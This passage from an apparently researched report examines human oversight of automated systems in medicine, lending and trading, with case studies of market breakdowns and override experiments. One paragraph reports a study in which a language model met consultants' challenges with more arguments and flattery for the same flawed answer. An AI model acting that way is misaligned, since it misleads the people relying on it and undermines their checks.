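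The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses got better when the AI was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions, but by too little, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

The AI's help sometimes made decisions worse because the radiologists treated its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease has an even chance of being present, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 3 to 1. If the AI also gives odds of 3 to 1 based on independent evidence, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the AI is only responding to the same shadow, the probability stays at 75%. Giving the AI's advice too little weight can't explain the harm on its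 own, because even a little weight on good advice should improve a decision.

A trader who checks a model's forecast against a chart of the same prices can also miss the model's errors. After market conditions change, the forecast and her reading of the chart can both be wrong for the same reason, and their agreement will make her more confident.

The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the diagnoses. This gives some support to the idea that people can add context, although the patients were not from a new population. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that either a radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone, and that few should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. A lender could similarly send some applications to a loan officer without the model's score. But their rule uses the AI's own prediction to choose who decides, so it can miss unfamiliar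 applicants, as can a rule that refers only borderline loans.

Whether people notice errors also depends on how carefully they check. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) again found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, but also that they made less effort when the AI was confident. Both can be true because a person can check less and still give her own opinion too much weight. Similarly, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) found that recruiters with a better AI made less effort than those with a worse one.

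This saves time as long as the model works. But reviewers base their effort on the model's past record and stated confidence, and both can be out of date after a shift. A reviewer who has seen a credit model do well for five years has good reason to read its decisions quickly, and she will probably still be reading quickly in the month it starts to fail. The model's confidence can also affect her confidence in her own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed.

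### One real alert in a hundred

Firms often try to direct people's attention by having software flag suspicious orders. Suppose 1 order in 10,000 is bad. A filter flags 99% of the bad orders, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged order is really bad:

P(bad | alert) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.98%

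About 1 alert in 100 is real. Good orders are so common that the 1% that the filter wrongly flags far outnumber all the bad ones. People who judge an alert by the filter's 99% accuracy and forget how rare bad orders are make a mistake that psychologists call base-rate neglect.

The table shows what this means for a desk that sends 100,000 orders a day. The last row is for a hypothetical turbulent day when ten times as many orders as usual are bad and the filter, tuned for calmer markets, wrongly flags 10% of good orders.

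| Filter and day | Bad orders | Alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10 | 1,010 | 10 | 1% |
| Ordinary day, false-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 10 | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| Turbulent day | 100 | 10,089 | 99 | 1% |

At 30 seconds per alert, one person would need about eight and a half hours to review the ordinary day's alerts and 84 hours to review the turbulent day's. To review the turbulent day's alerts in the same working day, they would have about three seconds for each one, when a mistake is most likely and the alerts are no more informative than before.

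If only 0.98% of alerts are real, a reviewer who dismisses every one without reading it is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who reads them all carefully still has a 37% chance of finding nothing real in a batch of 100. As her dismissals keep turning out to be harmless, she comes to believe that alerts don't matter. Reading them can still be worthwhile for the firm. If a bad order costs £50,000, checking an alert is worth about £490, far more than 30 seconds of anyone's time. But the reviewer finds every false alarm tedious and may never see a real one, so a habit of clicking through warnings is understandable. In 2022, a Citigroup trader who dismissed warnings let an erroneous order reach the market.

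If the reviewer's attention slips and she recognises only half of the real alerts, she and the filter together stop 0.99 × 50%, or just under half, of the bad orders. A more sensitive filter would hardly help, because even at 100% sensitivity only about 1 alert in 100 would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more. A second filter with the same error rates would raise the share of real alerts to about half, provided its errors are independent of the first filter's. Two filters that both compare an order's price with yesterday's range would not meet this condition, because they would mostly flag the same good orders.

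### Do warnings and explanations help?

A warning can still change how people use a model if it tells them something they didn't know. In a second experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues had software warn participants when the facts of a case were outside the usual range. The warnings brought people's forecasts 35% closer to the best possible forecast. Endorsements, which told people that a case was ordinary, brought them 28% closer, and the two together brought them 49% closer. A third experiment found that the messages also worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

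If a 49% cut applied to the errors in the first experiment, people with both kinds of message would still be roughly 24% to 41% further from the best forecast than people who saw only one kind of case. Participants in an online experiment also don't receive a thousand warnings a day. A trader who does might pay far less attention to the same message after a few weeks of false alarms.

People may find a warning easier to use if they understand the data behind it. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) showed participants a score for how well each input to a medical model matched its training data, then asked them to pick out the high-scoring inputs themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their choices and the correct ones was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sound recordings and 0.64 for motion data. The score also affected people's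 medical decisions most when the input was an image, possibly because images are easier to interpret. Order-book data are probably more like motion data than images.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, describes an experiment with game players in which an AI either recommended a move or only signalled that the position deserved attention. Recommendations improved the immediate move more, but players who received only signals made more effort, thought more carefully and played better afterwards. A desk that wants its traders to be able to take over from the system might prefer signals, though traders may have less time to think than game players do.

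Explanations are a common alternative to warnings, but they have a poor record of helping people catch errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) found that people who could see how a simple model worked were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes, seemingly because they had too much information to take in. Liu and colleagues let some participants change a defendant's age or record and see how the prediction changed. Participants in the defendant tasks found this useful, but it did not make them more accurate or less likely to share the model's mistakes.

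Zhang and colleagues' own experiment helps explain this. They asked 200 people to classify biographies with help from a model that was wrong on about a quarter of them. Highlighting the words behind a prediction made people less likely to accept a wrong answer in easy cases, but not in hard ones. An explanation can help someone see that a teacher's biography doesn't describe a professor, but it helps less when they have no firm view of their own, as is likely with a borrower or a market unlike any they have seen.

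### Advice from language models

The fluent reasons language models give for their recommendations may make the problem worse. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* summarises an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's verdict, and some also saw its written reasons. The reasons made the verdict more persuasive but did not make the evaluators' decisions more accurate.

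A trader can question a language model, unlike a conventional forecast, but doing so might not expose a mistake. According to State of AI, a newsletter-style summary of research, Randazzo and colleagues (2026) studied more than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used a language model. When the consultants checked its facts or pointed out inconsistencies, the model often produced more arguments and flattering language in support of the same flawed answer. This account is second-hand, and the study doesn't test a change in conditions, but it suggests that an overseer should check a language model's claim against an outside source, such as the price feed or the central bank's own statement, rather than ask the model to defend it.

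### From crowd workers to a trading desk

The closest of these studies to trading is Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2021), *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them*, a stock-price forecasting experiment in which people could revise an algorithm's forecast as they wished. On average, people relied about as much on a bad algorithm as on a good one, though Tse and colleagues specify in a later version that this was the result without a practice stage. People with experience of the task relied less on the algorithm. Greater scepticism is useful if the model has stopped working, but experienced traders also have to know when to trust it.

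Some features of laboratory studies make participants look worse than traders would. The crowd workers in Liu and colleagues' study knew little about pretrial release and earned about $11 an hour, whereas traders know their markets and can lose their jobs over a bad decision. Traders also have information that the model lacks, and the radiologists benefited from that kind of information. But most of the radiologists would have done better to trust the AI more, despite their expertise, so professional training does not by itself teach people how to combine their judgement with a model's.

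In other ways, the laboratory task is easier than trading. Half of the cases in Liu and colleagues' experiments were unfamiliar, so participants saw one about every minute, and they had no time limit. A trader may not see one for months and then have seconds to respond. The experiments also put a person in the loop for every case, whereas traders in electronic markets are mostly on the loop and must notice a problem among thousands of orders before they can judge it. The exact percentages from these studies are therefore of little use on a trading desk. The mistakes behind them are more likely to occur in trading too, particularly double counting, which appeared among working professionals, and reduced effort, which appeared among both recruiters and online participants.

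All the unfamiliar cases in these experiments differed from the training data in some way that software could measure. When bonds stopped cushioning falls in shares in 2022, a warning based on unusual inputs could have failed to trigger for much of the time. None of these experiments tested whether people would have noticed such a change without a warning.

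## What did people do when automated markets broke down?

Official investigations of market breakdowns show what overseers do under real pressure. Four events are especially useful: the US crash of 6 May 2010, Knight Capital's software failure of 1 August 2012, the disorderly opening of the New York Stock Exchange on 24 August 2015 and Citigroup's mistyped order of 2 May 2022. All four were over within hours, whereas quantitative funds' losses in August 2007 built up over several days.

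The Knight and Citigroup cases involved internal errors, so they are evidence of how well people intervene, but not of how well they recognize that market conditions have changed. In 2010 and 2015 the market itself changed, though only briefly, and overseers had to work out what was happening as well as what to do.

These cases don't show how often human intervention succeeds, because regulators investigate the orders that got through. A trader who cancels a bad order after two seconds usually leaves no public record.

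### The crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices had been falling for much of the day amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm set to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

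That rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next, and if 100,000 trade, it sells 9,000. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose software holds positions very briefly, were passing many of the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume was no longer a good guide to how much selling the market could absorb. In the terms used earlier, P(y | x) had changed, where x is volume and y is the amount of selling the market can absorb.

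The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell this many contracts, with people entering some of the orders by hand and algorithms that took account of price and time. On 6 May the sale took about 20 minutes. The difference suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered, but the market was also under much more stress that day.

The E-mini's price fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes. At 2:45:28, a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the contract trades, paused trading for five seconds without exchange staff having to decide anything. The mechanism triggers when the next trades would push the price outside a set range. Traders could still submit orders during the pause, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. In slides from that May, SEC and CFTC (2010) staff also dated the start of the rebound to this pause.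 The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but buyers had a chance to return while no sales were pushing the price down. The fund company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, by which time prices were rising fast.

People had more to do in the second part of the crash, when the trouble reached individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. When those systems paused, the people in charge had to decide whether to switch them back on.

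CFTC and SEC staff interviewed many of these firms. Their traders knew something was badly wrong, but not what. The firms said their main concern was that a faulty data feed might be giving them wrong prices. They also had to check their losses, their position limits and whether their systems could cope with the volume. Because so many kinds of securities had fallen together, some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

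They also worried that the exchanges would later cancel trades at extreme prices. Suppose a firm buys a $30 share for $10 and sells a similar share elsewhere to limit its risk. If the exchange cancels the purchase, the firm is left with only the sale and loses money if prices recover. So even a trader who was certain that $10 was a mistake could have a good reason not to buy.

Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but people could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume, so they concentrated on a few securities. With few real buyers left, some sell orders reached placeholder bids, some as low as a penny, that market makers had never expected anyone to use. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities,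 made at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values shortly before.

By about 3 p.m., most prices had returned to more reasonable levels as firms checked their data and began to trade again. The firms had explained their own conduct to investigators, so they had reason to make their caution sound well considered. Still, stopping was sensible for a single firm that couldn't trust its data, but it did harm because many firms stopped within minutes of each other.

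Expecting traders to identify the cause in that time would have been unrealistic. Five years later, US prosecutors charged the British trader Navinder Sarao with manipulating the E-mini market, partly through large orders on 6 May that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

### Opening shares by hand on 24 August 2015

The New York Stock Exchange assigns each listed stock to a designated market maker, a firm responsible for keeping trading in it orderly. Buy and sell orders build up before the market opens at 9:30, and the market maker looks for a single price at which to match them in an opening auction. If there are too many sellers, it can buy some of the shares itself. Software can do all this on an ordinary day, but when a stock is likely to open far from its last price, a person on the trading floor usually takes over.

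On Monday 24 August 2015, many shares needed human attention at the same time. Chinese shares had fallen by more than 8% overnight, and S&P 500 futures fell to their 5% limit before the New York opening. The exchange had suspended the usual requirement for market makers to publish a likely range for the opening price. This was meant to save time, but it left everyone else with less information about where shares would open.

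Many shares opened several minutes late, and some much later. A market maker who waits gives buyers time to see the imbalance and send in orders, so a slow opening can produce a better price than a fast one. But the delays caused problems elsewhere, particularly for exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

Dealers in these funds estimate what a fund is worth from the prices of the shares it holds. Suppose a fund is divided equally among the shares of 100 companies, and only 60 have opened, each down 5%. If the other 40 turn out to be unchanged, the fund has lost 3% of its value, but if they are down 10%, it has lost 7%. The dealer also can't hedge by trading the 40 that haven't opened. Many dealers protected themselves by offering very low prices or not trading, and the prices of some funds fell by more than 30%, although the shares they held had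 fallen much less.

Automatic rules paused trading for five minutes in any security whose price moved too far. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day, most of them in exchange-traded funds. The pauses gave people time to think, but they also removed more of the prices that dealers needed. As the remaining shares opened and the pauses expired, dealers could value the funds again, and the most extreme prices disappeared during the morning. No single decision ended the disorder. The S&P 500 still closed almost 4% lower, so part of the fall reflected real news.

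It is hard to say whether automatic openings would have done better, because software designed for normal mornings could have opened shares promptly at terrible prices. But the morning showed that a manual fallback has limited capacity. Market makers who could set one difficult price carefully had to set many within a few minutes.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) traced Knight's failure to Power Peg, software that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

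In July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, the system that sends orders to exchanges. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and used the same software switch. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When Knight turned on the switch, seven servers would run the new code, while the eighth would run Power Peg without a working counter.

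The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, when Knight's systems began sending staff automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The systems sent 97 of these before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Someone who did might have found the problem in time, but the messages' importance is easier to see in hindsight, since they named a feature that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

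After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell.

Senior staff saw the positions growing on their monitoring screen as soon as the market opened. But the screen sent no alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and didn't show each account's limit, so users had to remember it. The unwanted positions were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones had come from.

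Knight relied mainly on its technology staff to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made matters worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too. If the router divided orders equally among its servers, the share of affected orders would have risen from one in eight to all.

The staff recognised that something was wrong and tried to fix it by undoing the latest change. This was a reasonable guess, because undoing the latest change is a common way to fix software and the trouble had started on the new code's first day of use. But the seven updated servers were fine and the eighth was faulty because it lacked the update, so undoing the update was the wrong fix.

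Knight's staff could instead have disconnected the router and looked for the fault afterwards. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. Disconnecting the router would have disrupted customers, since it handled about 1% of US share trading, but that would very likely have cost far less than $10 million a minute. Stopping early would probably have reduced the loss by a larger proportion than the trading time, because smaller positions are easier to sell without moving the price.

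The staff couldn't see that figure at the time, and Knight had no procedure to tell them when to disconnect. The SEC found that they needed clear guidance. It also pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it. A limit on the ratio between the two would have stopped the router without anyone needing to understand Power Peg. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies, triggered by their profits and losses, but the router had none.

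A smaller incident in October 2011 had given Knight a warning. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems, a market-making desk kept using the test data on Monday morning and sent out prices based on it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. It also had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data, which would have helped it detect other mismatches between a system's inputs and the real market.

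The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, and Knight did not admit or deny the findings. The SEC's account focuses on the missing controls because the agency was enforcing a rule on risk controls.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a UK bank holiday, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares as a hedge. The tool that traders often used to work out a basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order was for $444 billion.

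The trader checked the order, but looked only at a field that was supposed to show its value. The price feed for that field was down, and the software had replaced the missing price with −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. This looked like the number the trader expected, but it was the trader's own entry multiplied by −1 and provided no independent check. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

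A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and overrode them without reading the full list. Even at one second per warning, reading it would have taken about 12 minutes. The most relevant warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom and showed only that the value could not be found because market data were missing.

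The number of warnings doesn't fully explain what happened. The trader also clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which showed in a short table that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion in total, more than 3,000 times the intended sale. The trader had already checked what looked like the right number and may have treated this pop-up as a formality.

Automatic controls stopped most of the basket:

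| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each share separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares, so large orders below those limits could still pass. In 2013, Citigroup had introduced a hard block on the total value of a basket at its equivalent desk in New York, but it had not extended the block to London. That block, set at $4 billion at the time of the order, would have cancelled the whole order. The execution algorithm also helped by spreading the sales over the day.

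The monitoring teams did worse. At 08:48, eight minutes before the order, the team that normally watched these trades handed its work to another desk because of planned leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds and didn't escalate them. European share prices then began to fall, and an index of shares outside the UK dropped just over 4% within five minutes.

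The desk noticed the fall, which was caused by an order from their own firm, and looked for outside news to explain it. Staff called other trading desks, read the newswires and answered questions from clients, but they didn't connect the fall with the alerts on their own system. A separate risk team had software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, says in its *Final Notice* (2024) that this team e-mailed the desk at 09:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

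The trader found the mistake by accident at 09:07, when they opened a risk screen to check a junior colleague's booking. They expected a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million, which was growing quickly. The problem was obvious because the trader expected a specific number, whereas Knight's staff had to remember their limits to tell whether a position was too large. The trader went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 09:10:30.

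Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, or about $100 million a minute. More than ten minutes passed before the trader noticed, and another three and a half before the cancellation worked. At the average pace, the firm would have sold about $350 million in those last few minutes. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it almost £62 million in total.

One of the controls that let part of the order through still had a setting from an earlier change in market conditions. The control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets much more volatile, the desk that later covered the monitoring raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. This was reasonable at the time, since the old setting could have interrupted many legitimate trades, but nobody reviewed the change over the next two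 years to see whether it was still needed. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, and Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days later. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the lower threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales.

The same desk had also made a mistake in 2018 by acting on only half the information. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from another bank, so Citigroup placed matching buy and sell orders to trade at the closing price. The exchange rejected both because they were too large. The desk saw the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders and sent the first, for 2 million shares with no price limit. It didn't see the rejected sale until the market had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software didn't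 show that the two original orders belonged together, and the trader hadn't told the desk.

### Stopping a system and finding the cause

| Event | Type | Duration | First human action | What stopped the losses or disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | Sudden change in the market | About 20 minutes for the most extreme movements | Traders checked data and risk after their systems had paused | A five-second automatic pause in futures, then the gradual return of buyers for shares |
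| Knight, 1 August 2012 | Software error | About 45 minutes | Technology staff looked for the fault while trading continued | Knight stopped the router's orders |
| 24 August 2015 | Extreme market conditions | Mostly the first hour of trading | Market makers delayed openings and set prices by hand | Shares opened, pauses expired and dealers returned |
| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | Typing error | About 14 minutes | Monitoring staff called other desks and read the news | The trader cancelled the order |

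In 2010, at Knight and at Citigroup, people soon saw that something was wrong but had trouble finding out why. This means that recognition, the first step in the formula for a useful intervention, really has two parts:

P(recognise) = P(notice) × P(identify the cause in time | notice)

Suppose an overseer has a 90% chance of noticing a problem but only a 40% chance of then identifying its cause in time. She can help at most 36% of the time if she must know the cause before acting, but up to 90% of the time if she may stop the system as soon as she notices a problem. Knight's staff would have benefited from a rule that let them do this, because they could have stopped the router without knowing about Power Peg.

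The rule is riskier when the whole market is in trouble, as the withdrawals of 2010 showed. Overseers therefore need to find out quickly whether their own firm is causing the problem, and its share of trading volume is a useful clue. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the volume. If staff had seen this figure on a screen, they would have known within minutes that the disturbance was probably their own. At Citigroup, a similar comparison might have led the covering desk to check its own order list before the newswires. Volume share wouldn't settle every case, because a firm with a small share can still set off a larger movement. In May 2010, for example, the fund company's algorithm was aiming for only 9% of the volume.

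## Do human overrides improve results when conditions change?

An override improves on an automated decision only if the person has information that the system lacks and acts on it in the right cases. Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 decisions by a credit model. In 50 of them she knows something useful, for example that the applicant has just lost its biggest customer. She reverses those 50 and is right 80% of the time. If each correct reversal gains the bank £1,000 and each wrong one costs it £1,000, she adds £40,000 − £10,000 = £30,000. If she also reverses 200 other decisions on instinct and is right 40% of the time, those reversals lose £120,000 − £80,000 = £40,000. Overall, the bank is £10,000 worse off than if it had followed the model every time.

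Her instinctive reversals, like the random overrides of pretrial predictions, do better after a shift simply because the model is wrong more often. If the model is then wrong in 55% of those 200 cases, her reversals gain £20,000. A run of good overrides in a crisis therefore doesn't show that people understood what had changed.

A proper test would let a random half of the staff override the system, and compare the two halves both before and after a change:

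Extra value of overrides in new conditions = (result with overrides − result without) after the change − (result with overrides − result without) before it

The evidence does not settle whether human overrides improve results when conditions change. Field experiments with lenders and shops varied how much discretion people had, but they were not designed to study a change in conditions. The pandemic did change conditions abruptly, but nobody randomly assigned who could intervene.

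### Car parts and trade credit

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its merchants could override a data-driven tool's recommendations because they might know things that were not in its data. Overall, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A growing product usually has a short sales history, which gives the tool little data to learn from. A merchant may know how many of the relevant cars are on the road and when they will start to need repairs. A mature product has years of sales data, so a merchant's opinion is less likely to add useful information.

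Overrides don't always improve results when conditions change. Demand for the declining products was changing too, but it had a long history, and the merchants' overrides did harm. Overrides probably helped with growing products because there was little data on them, not because their demand was changing. A retailer that looked only at the overall loss might stop its merchants from overriding anything, much as the US property company Zillow limited its pricing staff, and would lose their help with growing products.

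Lenders in a second experiment did better with more discretion. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with Credit2B, a company that scores the creditworthiness of business customers. Its 428 lenders were suppliers that let customers pay later, a form of short-term loan. Credit2B's neural network gave each customer a risk score and a recommended credit line. In December 2018, a random half of the lenders received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended line to reflect their own expertise and private information.

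The gap between the recommended credit line and the amount lent grew by 18% more among lenders who had the slider than in the control group. Total lending did not rise, so these lenders moved credit from some customers to others, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's.

As with the car parts, people helped most where there was little data. Nearly all of that improvement came from private firms without social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private firms that did use social media, the lenders with the slider did no better than the others. Costello and colleagues infer that the model could already use public information, even informal kinds, so people could add something only where there was little of it. Lenders also departed further from the model for newer customers.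 Some said they investigate a new customer thoroughly at the start, when the model has few past transactions to use.

Whether the overrides improved results also depended on the lender's goals. For customers that several suppliers were competing to serve, lenders with the slider took on more risk and had worse payment records, but their total orders rose by 68% more than the control group's, an effect so large that it needs confirmation. A risk manager who looked only at defaults would count those overrides as mistakes, but a lender may sensibly accept some late payments to win business. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), reports that the slider's effects were more pronounced in competitive markets and that credit risk fell overall.

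These results call for caution. The study compares more discretion with less, because lenders without the slider could also depart from the recommendations, and the average gap was already 62% before the experiment. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Sutherland notes in *Technology is changing lending* that the extra adjustments were concentrated on newer clients, and suggests that the slider may have worked by drawing lenders' attention to the choice. The most important limit for new conditions is that the outcomes cover only January and February 2019, when no comparable shock hit the borrowers. The experiment shows that lenders had private information, but in a recession that information can go out of date as fast as a model does.

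According to the slides *The value of Man in AI and Man*, loan officers at a Chinese lender to small businesses decided alone from 2016 to 2020, an AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers have since decided after seeing the AI's recommendation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, which is hard to put in a database, such as an impression of how well an owner runs the shop. They added less where their own interests conflicted with the lender's. Economic conditions differed greatly across the three periods, so comparing total profits between them would not isolate the officers' contribution.

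People without such information will find it hard to beat an algorithm. *AI Innovation for Credit* (Morse, 2024) cites a randomised experiment in car lending by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% fewer defaults than human underwriting. The experiment compared the algorithm with people working without it, so it doesn't rule out gains from a few well-chosen overrides. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. The encouragement may have helped by making officers look for cases where they knew more than the AI. Encouraging them to disagree more often for its own sake would risk more instinctive reversals like the 200 in the opening example.

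### The New York trading floor in March 2020

On 23 March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor and became fully electronic after several people there had tested positive for COVID-19. The closure was close to the test that the lending experiments lacked, because it removed people from a market already in turmoil.

*Does Floor Trading Matter?*, by Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, compares shares listed in New York with similar shares on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor. The pandemic disturbed both markets, so the comparison helps separate its effects from those of closing the New York floor. If the gap between buying and selling prices widened from 10 to 20 cents in New York and from 10 to 17 cents on Nasdaq, only the extra 3 cents would count as an effect of the closure.

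The gaps and pricing errors grew in New York relative to Nasdaq. University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) reports that pricing errors rose by 2% to 6%. Roesch, who works there, suggests that floor traders pass on information in ways that electronic trading does not, and that clients can give a broker some freedom in how to carry out an order. The floor partly reopened in two stages that differed in who could return. The researchers used these differences to test what mattered, and the results suggested that face-to-face contact did.

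The study is evidence that human judgement can be useful in handling orders, but only indirect evidence that it is useful in overruling a system. The closure kept floor brokers from trading, and their job is to handle orders for clients, not to stop a faulty algorithm. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) explains that the exchange's designated market makers, who had opened shares by hand in August 2015, carried on from elsewhere.

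The closing auction, which sets each share's official price for the day, provides contrary evidence. In the minutes before the close, the exchange publishes an indicative price and the volume of matched orders to show traders where the auction is heading. Hu and Murphy (2020) found in *Vestigial Tails?* that this information was much better while the floor was closed. At 3:55 p.m., five minutes before the close, matched volume rose from 56% to 84% of the final total, and the gap between the indicative and final prices shrank by about 31%. Both changes are relative to Nasdaq, and both disappeared after the floor reopened on 26 May.

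The floor brokers' privileges could explain this better than any failure of judgement. Most traders had to send their closing orders by 3:50, but floor brokers could enter or cancel orders almost until the close, and the published figures left their orders out until 3:55. With the brokers gone, everyone else could see more of the demand. In a later version of their paper, Hu and Murphy argue that the exchange was giving up accurate prices in return for flexibility. The two studies measure different things, so both can be right, but their findings about the close are hard to reconcile fully, because an earlier version of the first study, which Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* quotes, found that the closure did the most harm around the opening and closing auctions.

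Neither study can show that people matter more in a crisis than in normal times. The floor had never closed before while electronic trading continued, so there is no calm period without brokers for comparison. Pricing errors might also have risen by 2% to 6% if the exchange had sent its brokers home when markets were calm. The exchange's own researchers also found wider spreads after the closure, but they compared the weeks before 20 March with those after 23 March, when share prices had begun to rebound from a record fall.

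### Overlays on loan-loss models

Banks faced the same shift with a different kind of override. A bank has to set money aside for the losses it expects on its loans, and it usually estimates them with a model:

Expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed

The model links the probability of default to forecasts of economic conditions such as unemployment and output. An overlay is an amount that staff add to or subtract from the result when they think the model is missing something.

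In 2020 output collapsed, which in earlier recessions had meant a wave of defaults. This time governments paid wages and guaranteed loans, lenders let borrowers postpone payments, and far fewer borrowers defaulted than the economic inputs would have implied in the past. In the terms used earlier, P(y | x) had changed, where x is the economy and y is default. Some of the inputs were also far outside anything in the data.

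An example with invented numbers shows why an overlay could raise or lower a model's loss forecast. A bank has £1 billion of loans and loses 40% of the amount owed when a borrower defaults. In a normal year 2% default, so it expects to lose £8 million. In the spring of 2020 its model, built on earlier recessions, forecasts a default rate of 7% and a loss of £28 million. Staff judge that government support will prevent many of those defaults, so they subtract £12 million. A year later the economy has recovered and the model's forecast is back to £8 million, but the support is about to end. Staff now worry that the support only delayed some defaults, so they add £6 million.

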